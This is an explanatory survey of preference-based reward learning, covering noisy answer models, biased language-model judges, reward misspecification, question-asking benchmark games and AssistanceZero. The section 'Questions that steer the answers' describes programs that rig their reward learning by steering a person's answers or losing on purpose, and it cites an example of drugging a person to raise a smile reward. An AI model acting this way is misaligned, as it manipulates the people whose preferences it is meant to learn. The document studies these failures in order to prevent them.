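### Counting contradictions

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) keeps every candidate, however many answers contradict it. Its method, ANOLE (adaptation with noisy oracle), first trains on many related tasks, such as running in different directions. It learns to describe each task by a short list of numbers and to predict from that list which of two trajectories is better for the task. Given a new task, it draws a pool of these lists as candidates, asks ten questions, and picks the candidate that the fewest answers contradict.

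To choose its questions, ANOLE uses a measure from research on the Rényi-Ulam game, the version of twenty questions with lies. It counts the ways in which the remaining answers could turn out if a candidate were true and the person stayed within a permitted number of errors:

volume of a candidate = Σ C(n, ℓ), for ℓ from 0 to the number of errors still permitted

Here n is the number of questions left, and C(n, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose which ℓ of their answers are wrong. Suppose the program permits two errors and has asked four of its ten questions. A candidate that no answer has contradicted has a volume of 1 + 6 + 15 = 22. One contradiction reduces this to 7, two reduce it to 1, and three reduce it to 0. Each question has two possible answers, and the program asks the question for which the larger of the two possible remaining total volumes is smallest. Candidates with several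 contradictions hardly affect the choice of questions, but they stay in the pool and can still be chosen at the end.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated movement tasks, with ten questions per session and a 20% chance of error on each answer. It did better than random questions and a greedy search that, when choosing questions, ignored every candidate that contradicted an answer. The greedy search did as well as ANOLE when there were no errors, but errors worsened its results much more than ANOLE's. ANOLE allowed for two errors, and at this error rate about a third of ten-question sessions contain more.

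In a small test, a human participant answered 200 questions on each of three tasks and got 6.2% of them wrong. The participant judged the trajectories by an assigned goal, so the test measures mistakes in applying a known goal, not uncertainty about what one wants.

With γ at 0.2, batch cutting removes a candidate that contradicts three answers in the first batch, even if it agrees with every later answer. It keeps a candidate that contradicts two answers in each of 50 batches, or 100 in total. A total count, as in ANOLE, would rank the first candidate above the second. Bayes' rule with a slip rate also uses the whole record, and gives less weight to contradictions on close pairs.

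### Judging decisions instead of totals

Random slips average out over many answers, but errors that follow a pattern don't. One possible pattern concerns short clips. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with the lower regret, which here means how much the behaviour in the clip loses compared with the best possible behaviour:

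regret of a clip = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. This formula applies when actions have predictable results. The model replaces the difference in total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in regret.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and starts five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of either answer. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first. A program that assumes answers depend on total reward would fit these answers by giving extra reward to each step towards the goal.

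Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the usual model, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that matched people's interests better. They also prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even if people never err, which isn't always so for answers based on total reward.

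The regret model has its own weaknesses. The program must work out or approximate the best behaviour under every candidate, and people must be able to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The model may also lead the program to misread answers from people who care about lucky outcomes, because it treats buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even when the ticket wins. Designers can often avoid choosing between the two models, because they make identical predictions if actions have predictable results and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end.

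### Teachers who differ in reliability

When several people answer, the program needs a way to weight each person's answers and choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a reliability β, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option.

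The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. The table shows the information gain from one answer in two situations, each with two equally likely possibilities:

| What the program doesn't know | Teacher with β = 1 | Teacher with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether path A is better or worse than B by 1 point | 0.16 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Whether path A is better than B by 1 point or by 3 | 0.07 bits | 0.009 bits |

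In the second case, the reliable teacher picks path A almost every time, whether the difference is 1 or 3. The less reliable teacher picks B 27% of the time if the difference is 1 and 5% if it is 3, so how often they make mistakes indicates the size of the difference.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with reliabilities between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. At each step, their program queried the teacher whose answer would reduce its error most in expectation. This worked better than always querying the most reliable teacher or picking one at random. The program started with reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as its estimates of which options were better became more certain.

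The program was given every teacher's reliability, and all the teachers had the same reward. In practice it would have to estimate the reliabilities, for instance by asking several people the same questions. If their tastes differ, a program that assumes a shared reward may treat someone with unusual tastes as unreliable.

### Options that people cannot compare

A person may be unable to say whether a path that endangers the laptop is better than one that comes uncomfortably close to their face. If the program makes them pick one, they answer arbitrarily, and after many such answers the program estimates that the paths are about equally good.

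Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add two further answers, "equal" and "incomparable". Their model gives each trajectory a separate value for each of d objectives. Let δ be the list of differences between the two trajectories. Each answer then has a score:

- first better: sum(δ)/2
- second better: −sum(δ)/2
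- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × √d × sd(δ) + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(score). The standard deviation, sd(δ), is large when one trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another. α and β measure how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ measures how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives.

This example has two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first path is better by 3 on both, the model gives "first better" a probability of 84%. If the paths are the same on both, "equal" is the most likely answer, at 48%. If the first path is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other, "incomparable" has a probability of 94%. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to the sum of the objectives, can't distinguish the last two cases.

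The extra answers make learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that behaves correctly in clear cases has a fitting problem with more than one valley, so the program may get stuck at a poor solution. Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the reward. They reveal the sum of the objectives, but with two objectives they don't show which is which, and with three or more they fit infinitely many sets of objectives. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance. The evidence so far is mathematical, with a grid-world illustration, so it isn't clear how people would use the four buttons. The model also doesn't cover people who press "incomparable" because the question is confusing.

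### Language-model judges with a systematic bias

Language models can compare responses more cheaply than people, but their errors tend to follow patterns. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how active learning can undo the precaution of first checking the judge against human answers. Suppose a judge favours long responses by 10 percentage points on programming questions and short ones by 10 points on casual questions. On an even mix, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If the program rates programming questions as more informative and asks about them 80% of the time, the answers it gets are biased towards long responses by an average of 6 points.

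Du and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the bias together:

log odds of the judge's answer = difference in human reward + judge's bias on this pair

A smaller set of human answers, which contain only the first term, helps to separate the two. Some pairs don't help much with this. If the better response is usually also the longer one, the judge's preference for it could come from either term. When the reward and the bias are one number each, the useful information is:

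useful information = A − C²/D

A is the information about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias if the reward were known, and C measures how much their effects overlap. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, the information about the reward falls from 1 to 0.19 when the bias is unknown. The method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), uses this reduced information to choose comparisons and gives more weight to errors that would change the final behaviour.

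The researchers tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using 17 judges. Each program got 32 to 512 new human answers and 256 to 1,024 judge answers:

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Correctly predicted human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human answers only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Judge pairs at random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
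| Judge pairs with the least certain answers | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Same as NAOD, but without subtracting C²/D | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29% lower than that of the otherwise identical rule that ignores the overlap. But the researchers measured regret against a reward fitted to other human answers, and the share of correctly predicted choices barely changed. NAOD also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons, answered by both humans and judges, to learn how the judges were biased. In a simulation with too few such comparisons, NAOD did worse than the simpler rule.

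### When the true reward is not a candidate

Bayes' rule compares candidates only with one another. If they all predict the answers badly, the least bad one still ends up with nearly all the probability. Barnett and colleagues' proof that the belief converges on the true weights therefore requires those weights to start with a probability above zero. Drago and colleagues show that their own model has the same limit. If the person doesn't fit the model, more data bring the program closer to the nearest available description of the person, but never to an exact one.

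Suppose the person in the coffee example cares only about the noise of the robot's motors, which no feature measures. Only two candidates are left, "laptop first" and "person first". The program keeps asking about pairs like A and B, where each candidate gives a different path the higher reward and an 82% chance of being chosen. The path that leaves the person more room happens to be the quieter one in 60% of the pairs, so the person picks it 60% of the time.

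Each of these answers makes "person first" 4.5 times as probable relative to "laptop first", and each opposite answer cancels one of them. After ten answers, six for "person first" and four against, the belief in "person first" is 95%. After 100 answers in the same proportion, the odds are about ten trillion to one, so a program that checked only its own entropy would stop, highly confident in "person first". Yet "person first" predicts the answers worse than a coin toss, with an average log-likelihood of −0.80 compared with −0.69 for guessing.

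Two checks can reveal the problem:

- **Compare confidence with accuracy.** The program expects to be right on 82% of new pairs, or about 16 out of 20. If "person first" were true, 12 or fewer correct predictions would happen only 2% of the time.
- **Repeat some questions.** Someone who picks the quieter path with a 5% slip rate gives the same answer twice in about 90% of cases. Someone whose answers really were 40% random would do so in only 52%. If people agree with themselves much more often than the program can predict them, their answers depend on something the program doesn't measure. The repeats should be far apart and in a different order, so that people don't just remember what they said.

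The second check matters most when the program can also learn the scale of the weights. It would then shrink them until the predicted difference in reward fell from 1.5 to 0.4, and correctly predict a 60/40 split. Its confidence would match its accuracy, and it would model the person's answers as erratic.

A simple safeguard is to add a "none of the above" candidate that gives every answer a probability of 50%. Even if this candidate started at 1% in the example, it would reach 99.9% after 100 answers. That rise can't identify what is missing, but it gives the designer a reason to look for it. The program can then ask the person which feature mattered most, with "something else" as an option. Once the person mentions the noise, the designer can add a feature for it and recompute the belief from the old answers, if the program has kept them. A Gaussian process or a neural network can discover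 new combinations of its inputs, but it can't learn about noise from data that contain no information about it.

Adding candidates can also make the result worse, because a new candidate may fit people's mistakes better than the true reward does. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) considers a program that learns a concept from people's examples. The rule that fits best is "the things people would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. The same can happen with preference questions. If the camera can't see coffee dripping from the far side of the cup, a reward for a cup that looks clean on camera predicts the answers better than a reward for not spilling. Neither check would detect this, because the wrong reward predicts the answers very well. The designer could separate the two rewards by showing the same paths from a second camera, but would have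 to think of doing so.

Steiner hoped to solve the problem by having the program treat the examples as attempts to communicate and look for what the person meant. But the program would first have to identify the person as the one communicating, rather than, say, the whole process that produces the examples. This is again a problem of working out what someone is referring to, and Steiner did not find a way around it.

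### Questions that steer the answers

So far, we have treated the true reward as a fixed fact that the answers reveal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study programs that learn a reward while earning it. Such a program may steer its learning toward a reward that is easy to earn.

In their example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Banking pays 10 points and medicine pays 1. The result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

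| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

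A learning process is *unriggable* if the program's behaviour can't change the reward it expects, on average, to end up with:

Σ P(history | policy) × (average reward function after that history) is the same for every policy

The sum runs over all complete histories, and the same must hold from any point partway through. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the program discovers but doesn't create. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. The process in the second row of the table is unriggable, yet if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

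With a riggable process, the program may accept a loss that makes no sense under any of the rewards. If visiting the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still goes, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point from medicine. But under either the banking reward or the medicine reward, the trip itself only loses a point. An unriggable process can also go wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward for the other side's win instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the program switches, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

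Bayes' rule with a correct answer model is unriggable. In the coffee example, the first answer changes the belief in "person first" from 25% to either 41% or 9%, each with probability one half, so the average is still 25%. The average can shift if the question affects the answer and the model doesn't account for this. Suppose an explanation that draws attention to the person's space raises the chance of answer "B" from 50% to 80%. The average belief afterwards is 35%, although the program has learned nothing to justify the increase. Beliefs can still drift this way when the program picks questions only for their information gain, even though that criterion doesn't favour any one reward. Picking questions for the reward the program expects to earn creates an incentive to use such wording.

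Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the answer the person would have given under fixed conditions, whatever the program did. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes this answer as what a truthful guard would have said if asked immediately. For preference questions, a designer can approximate it by fixing their wording in advance and asking them all before the program starts earning rewards.

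In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader objects that an uninfluenceable learning process protects the choice of reward but not the person. For example, if the reward is fixed as the amount a person smiles, the program can't change what it is rewarded for, but it could still get more reward by giving the person a drug that makes them smile. The reader wants models that represent the person's state of mind separately from the rest of the world, so that designers can remove the incentive to manipulate it. The reader also warns that a program may behave strangely if it assumes its learning is uninfluenceable when it isn't, as with the biased wording above.

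A deeper objection is that people may have no settled preference until someone asks. Steiner points out that people's judgments of what is good depend on context, and *Learning and manipulating learning* accepts that observable facts alone don't establish what people prefer. It replies that designers must choose a rule connecting answers to rewards, and can at least choose one that the program can't exploit. On this view, the conditions under which people answer are part of the definition of what they want, and the designer has to justify those conditions.

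Designers can measure how much a question affects the answers by randomly giving people different versions of it, with the options in another order, a neutral explanation, or different questions beforehand. With 100 people per version, a change from 50% to 65% in the share choosing an option would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03). If the order of the options matters, the program can randomise it and include the bias in its answer model. If different explanations produce different preferences, the designer can't tell which preference to use by improving the model of errors, and has to ask people which explanation they consider fair.

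## Designing a preference-question game

With real users, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to check whether a program has found it. A preference-question game avoids this problem by using a hidden reward that the designer knows. The player, which can be a language model or any other program, asks a limited number of questions and then makes a decision. The designer can score both the questions and the decision.

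A simple example is the film game from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind benchmark for language models. A simulated user rates films by eight attributes, such as pace, realism and emotional intensity. Each attribute has a hidden weight from 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, and the user's score for a film is the weighted sum of its attributes. The player sees the attributes of 20 films and asks ten questions of the form "Would you prefer watching A over B?" The user answers "yes", "no" or "no preference". The player then recommends one of 40 other films.

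Designing such a game takes seven steps:

1. Choose the family of hidden rewards and how often each one occurs.
2. Fix the permitted questions and answers.
3. Choose who answers.
4. Set the number of questions.
5. Decide what to score.
6. Build a near-optimal Bayesian player as a yardstick.
7. Test players on rewards they didn't meet in training.

### The hidden rewards and the permitted questions

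The family of rewards should be too large for a player to guess the true one, but structured enough for a Bayesian player to handle. The film game meets both conditions, with 10⁸ equally likely sets of eight weights.

A simple family can also make the game too easy. No weight in the film game is negative, so a film that scored highly on all eight attributes would please every user, and the player wouldn't need to ask anything. Badola and colleagues therefore limit the total of each film's attribute scores, so a film with high scores on some attributes must have lower scores on others.

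The designer also decides what the player knows about how often each reward occurs. *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained to guess which of 1,000 famous people a user had in mind. The simulated user picked popular people more often, but the program did better when it started each game with equal probabilities than with the correct popularities, which made it hard to recover when the person was obscure. A correct prior can't hurt an ideal Bayesian player on average, so this result points to a weakness in how the program learned. A designer who trains players should try both priors.

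Restricting the questions to pairs of films lets a short program answer them exactly. The 20 films make 190 pairs, and Badola and colleagues can set some of the films' attributes to their minimum so that players can find pairs that differ in only a few respects. The permitted answers are less well chosen. The user says "no preference" only when two films have identical scores, which happens in 0.6% of pairs, so this answer adds almost no information. It would come up more often and be more useful if the user also gave it when the scores were close.

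### Who answers

A program that answers from the hidden reward is easy to run and makes results easy to reproduce, but those results may not hold with people. Hu and colleagues compared their question-asking system with an older one that chose questions by entropy. With the simulated user, the older system won about 95% of games and the new one 94%. With real people, who sometimes gave wrong answers, the older system won 71.3% of 1,000 games and the new one 75.9%. Both win rates were about 20 points lower with people, and the new system did better than the older one.

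A designer can also ask a person to answer according to an assigned reward. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), one player received a reward function for flights and explained the preferences to an assistant in their own words. This method produces human language and mistakes while the designer still knows the true reward. Like the assigned goals in Ren and colleagues' small test of ANOLE, it doesn't show how people answer questions about their own tastes.

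Unlike a simple program, a language model can answer questions in free-form language. But its answers may be inconsistent with the hidden reward, so the designer has to check a sample of them against it.

Whoever answers the questions, the player's model of the answerer shouldn't be exact, or the game will test only whether the player can calculate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) deliberately gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user.

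A small mismatch between how a player assumes the user answers and how the user does answer can waste questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a Bayesian player for the film game that assumes noisy answers, following the Bradley-Terry model, although the simulated user never errs. The player therefore expects to learn something by repeating a question. It repeated questions on 6% of turns and got the same answers again.

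### How many questions to allow

If the question budget is too small, no player can do well, and if it is too large, even random questions are good enough. A designer can test a Bayesian player and a random questioner with several budgets and choose one where their results differ widely.

Li and colleagues' results for another game in the benchmark illustrate this. The player has to work out three hidden logic circuits by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, and it may test 18 of the 24 possible inputs. The table shows how often a Bayesian player identified all three circuits:

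| Questions | Chosen by information gain | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 25% |
| 18 | 100% | 70% |

A limit of 12 questions shows the difference between the two ways of choosing questions much better than the official limit of 18. In Hu and colleagues' guessing game, the program won 80% of games with 14 questions, and going from 18 to 20 questions barely raised its win rate.

### What to score

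A designer who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere should measure how well the player recovers it, for example by the cosine between the true and estimated weights. If only the decision matters, the score should measure the decision. The film game scores the rank of the recommended film:

score = 100 × (1 − (rank − 1)/39)

The best of the 40 films scores 100, the worst scores 0, and a random pick averages 50. Li and colleagues also report how often the player recommends the best film, which is a stricter test.

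Neither measure shows how the player reached its result. As Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out, success in the final task doesn't indicate whether a model acquired the necessary information. Badola and colleagues separated the two parts of the film game by having one model ask the questions and another make the recommendation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro asked and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended, the score was 75.2. With the roles reversed, it was 75.7. Both parts therefore mattered, and using the weaker model for either one limited the score by about the same amount.

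It also helps to record how confident the player is, because a score based only on rank doesn't show when the player is confident and wrong. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), language models talked with a user to find out which task the user wanted. The largest Qwen3.5 model ranked the right task higher than a small model did. But on one set of tasks, the larger model was confident and wrong in 17.9% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the small model.

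### A yardstick and a fair test

A near-optimal Bayesian player shows roughly how well anyone could do with the given questions and budget. Finding the best film in 35% of games is much more impressive if this player finds it in only 56%. The same player can also grade each question by comparing its information gain with that of the best available question. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a Bayes-optimal assistant this way in a flight-recommendation game, and separately compares a language model's choices, policy and beliefs with the assistant's.

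Li and colleagues use the *particle player* as their benchmark. It draws 200,000 random sets of weights, adjusts their probabilities after every answer, and asks the question with the highest information gain. A better player could score slightly higher, because the particle player looks only one question ahead and ignores "no preference" answers.

The test games should differ from the training games in both the users and the films. If the films were the same, a model could learn which ones usually win and ignore the answers. Li and colleagues excluded all 1,000 test users and all 20 test film tables from their training games. But because the 1,000 test games share only 20 tables, the results depend more on those particular films than one would expect from 1,000 games. With the same number of games, it would be better to use more tables with fewer users each.

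### Why the player can find the best film without finding the weights

Ten answers with three options each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, or 15.8 bits. Identifying one of the 10⁸ sets of weights takes 26.6 bits, so ten answers can't fully determine the weights. In practice the player gets even less information, because it ignores the rare "no preference" answers and the others provide at most 10 bits in total. If every answer halved the candidates, about 98,000 sets would remain.

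Yet the particle player recommended the best film in 56.2% of the 1,000 test games, whereas a random pick would be right in 2.5%. It could do this because choosing a film takes much less information than identifying the weights. Picking one of 40 films takes at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, and many different users have the same favourite.

Suppose there are only two attributes. Film X scores 0.9 and 0.8, and film Y scores 0.4 and 0.9. A user prefers X whenever

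0.5 × w₁ > 0.1 × w₂

which means that the first weight only has to be more than a fifth of the second. This is true for 85 of the 100 possible pairs of weights. The player can recommend X to all those users without knowing which of the 85 pairs is right.

The player also starts with useful information. Since no weight is negative, a guess of 0.45 for every weight already has an average cosine of 0.85 with the true weights. The initial belief gives the user's favourite film an average probability of 7.5%, three times that of a random pick. After ten questions, the particle player's cosine is 0.96. Much of the improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 helps decide among the top few films.

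The remaining uncertainty matters mostly when several films are close. The particle player scored 96.5, so its recommendation had an average rank of about 2.4 out of 40. When it missed the best film, it typically chose one ranked around fourth.

Some of the ten bits also give information about weights that don't affect the choice. A rule like IDRL, which selects questions about the difference between leading options, might find the favourite more often, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

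### Training a language model on a Bayesian player's games

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a small language model could learn to play like a Bayesian. As its teacher, they mainly used a player that takes 3.3 seconds per game, compared with 54 for the particle player. The faster player keeps a separate bell curve for each weight, described by 16 numbers in all. It is less accurate because an answer often shows only that one weight is large relative to another, and separate curves can't represent that relationship.

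They had the teacher play newly generated games and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the teacher's output in 3,600 of them. One version learned only the questions and recommendations. Another also learned to write down the teacher's belief, which consisted of the estimated weights before every question and the predicted score of each of the 40 films before the recommendation.

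| Player | Best film found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 3.2% | 50.4 |
| Trained on actions only | 8.5% | 60.4 |
| Trained on actions and beliefs | 34.5% | 90.0 |
| Its teacher | 41.0% | 92.9 |
| Trained on the particle player's actions and beliefs | 40.9% | 93.1 |
| Particle player | 56.2% | 96.5 |

For comparison, in August 2025 Badola and colleagues reported scores of 84.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 82.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4 for GPT-4o. They used model versions from October 2024 to March 2025 and different prompts from Li and colleagues. The trained model therefore did better than the large general models of early 2025, but these scores don't show how it compares with those of late 2026.

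**Writing down the belief** made the largest difference. The model trained on actions alone asked fairly useful questions. An ideal calculation from its own questions and the answers would have found the best film in 30.5% of games, but the model found it in only 8.5%. Giving it the teacher's questions instead didn't help, because it couldn't estimate eight weights and compare 40 films without writing anything down. When it wrote out the weights and scores, it recommended the film with the highest written score 97.6% of the time.

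Li and colleagues decided to add the beliefs after seeing the first version fail on the test games, which could have biased the result. But the gain was about the same in 200 separate games, where the share of best films rose from 10.5% to 32.0%.

**Information-gain questions** also improved the model's results, but mostly, it seems, because the model could copy them better than random ones. A model whose teacher chose questions by information gain found the best film in 34.5% of games, compared with 17.6% when the teacher chose at random. The teachers themselves differed much less, at 41.0% and 37.3%, so only a small part of the 17-point gap seems to come from the value of the questions. The model trained on random questions asked about only two different pairs per game and repeated them for the rest of its turns. Random choices have no pattern to imitate, and always using the model's single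 most likely output probably caused much of the repetition.

For the same reason, a more accurate teacher isn't always better. Learning from the particle player improved results in the film game, but in the circuits game, the model trained on an exact Bayesian player's actions solved only 64% of games, compared with 92% for the model trained on the approximate player's. A large language model didn't work as the teacher either. Llama-3.1-70B found the best film in only 7.8% of the training games, and the small model trained on its actions found it in 5.2% of the test games.

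None of this carried over to a new game. Li and colleagues trained models on two of three games and tested them on the third, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word.

| New game | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: best film found | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
| Circuits: all three solved | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Words: attempts needed | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

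In the circuits game, training made the questions less informative. The models seem to have learned a procedure for each game rather than a general sense of what makes a question informative. An earlier study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues did find that training on a Bayesian model's predictions carried over from flights to shopping, but those language models didn't choose their own questions. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

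### A game without questions

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The assistant can learn about it by watching the person. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to building houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. An action by either player earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the building farther from it.

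The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, each of which is empty or contains one of nine kinds of block. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, although most actions are impossible at any moment. The counting bound of 1,329 yes/no answers applies if all goals are equally likely, but these goals are houses designed by people, with walls, floors and roofs in familiar arrangements. The assistant can also start helping long before it knows the whole house.

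The assistant uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each of the ten possible contents of every position, rather than listing goals. These 11,000 probabilities don't record links between positions, such as two walls having the same height, but the network can use what happens at one wall to predict the other. The probabilities are enough to estimate rewards because each position counts separately. If the network gives a position an 80% chance of being stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. Below 50%, placing stone loses points on average, so it is better to wait.

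AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the result of every move, whereas an assistant knows neither the goal nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both:

1. The network reads everything that has happened so far. It predicts which actions look promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, what the goal looks like, and what the person will do next.
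2. The program simulates possible futures. At each point, it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average result of that action so far, P(a) is the network's initial rating, N(a) is how often the search has tried the action, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much to explore.
3. It draws the person's next action from the network's prediction, works out the new state of the building, and averages the reward over the predicted goals.
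4. When it reaches a new situation, it adds the network's estimate of the remaining reward and updates the averages along the way.
5. After many simulations, it favours the actions that the search tried most often.
6. The researchers then train the network to match the choices of the search, the rewards that followed, the person's actual actions and the true goal.

Only the training uses the true goal. The finished assistant has to infer it.

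### What AssistanceZero achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated person in 1,000 games, using houses it had not seen in training. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from rewards without separately predicting the goal.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
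| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so the easiest way to improve was to avoid placing blocks. The best version of PPO earned points only for the assistant's own actions, which made the feedback clearer. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero did just as well using only its trained network, without searching during the game, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead.

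The assistant's success with real people depends on how realistic the simulated person is. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of how they act. Simulated people trained only to earn points were far too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. One trained only to imitate the recordings finished 9%, probably because small mistakes added up. The best compromise combined imitation with a search for rewarding actions and finished 26%. Assistants trained with the models that learned only to earn points performed worst when paired with other simulated people.

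With the combined model, the simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 179 with AssistanceZero, and 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a single step, such as moving left, is hard to judge in isolation.

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order. One helper was an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint.

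| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). This supports the simulation results, but the study was small, and because participants were following a blueprint, it doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone who is still deciding what to build.

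### What an action reveals

A comparison can provide at most one bit, and only about the two options the program chose to show. An action is a choice among everything the person could do at that moment, so if 100 actions are possible, it can provide up to 6.6 bits, although some of that reflects habit or chance. An action also shows what the person wants to do now, and it provides this information without extra effort because the person is already doing the work.

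A person's actions can also expose mistakes that the program wouldn't ask about. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. A program that chooses questions by information gain asks about what it is uncertain of, so it wouldn't ask about the height of the walls if it were confident in the wrong height.

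The assistant learns nothing about the goal from its own actions, because it chooses them without knowing the goal. Only the person's response can change its belief. AssistanceZero uses this to make its estimates less noisy. It evaluates its own action using the belief before the person acts, and the person's action using the belief afterwards.

However, an action is harder to interpret than an answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that an action's meaning depends on how the person would have acted under every other goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely. The first needs a block on top and a block at the side, and the second needs only blocks on top. The person starts by placing a block on top. If they don't care about the order, they would do this half the time under the first goal and always under the second, so the probability of the second goal rises to 67%.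 If they know the assistant is watching and would have started with the side block to make the first goal clear, the probability rises to 100%. An assistant that misjudges whether the person is trying to signal their goal will be too confident about that goal or not confident enough.

Actions also reveal a person's preferences only when the person reaches the relevant part of the task. Someone laying the floor gives few clues about the roof they want, and an assistant that can't ask has to wait until they start building it.

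## Having a language model write the questions

The player in the film game chooses from 190 questions and assumes that eight weights describe a person's taste. Outside such a game, nobody can list everything a person might want or every question that could be asked. A language model can write both the candidates and the questions in ordinary words. The program still needs a belief, a way to score questions, and a rule for updating the belief after each answer.

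### BED-LLM step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, combine Bayesian experimental design, the tradition of choosing observations by information gain, with an existing language model that they don't retrain. Their main test is the game of 20 Questions, in which the candidates are animals, famous people or things. On each turn, the program does the following:

1. **Propose candidates.** It asks the model for a varied list of candidates that fit the answers so far, aiming for at least 15.
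2. **Discard contradictions.** The model estimates how probable each earlier answer would be if a candidate were the true one. If any of these probabilities is below 20%, the program discards the candidate. It keeps the surviving candidates from the previous turn and gives all survivors the same probability.
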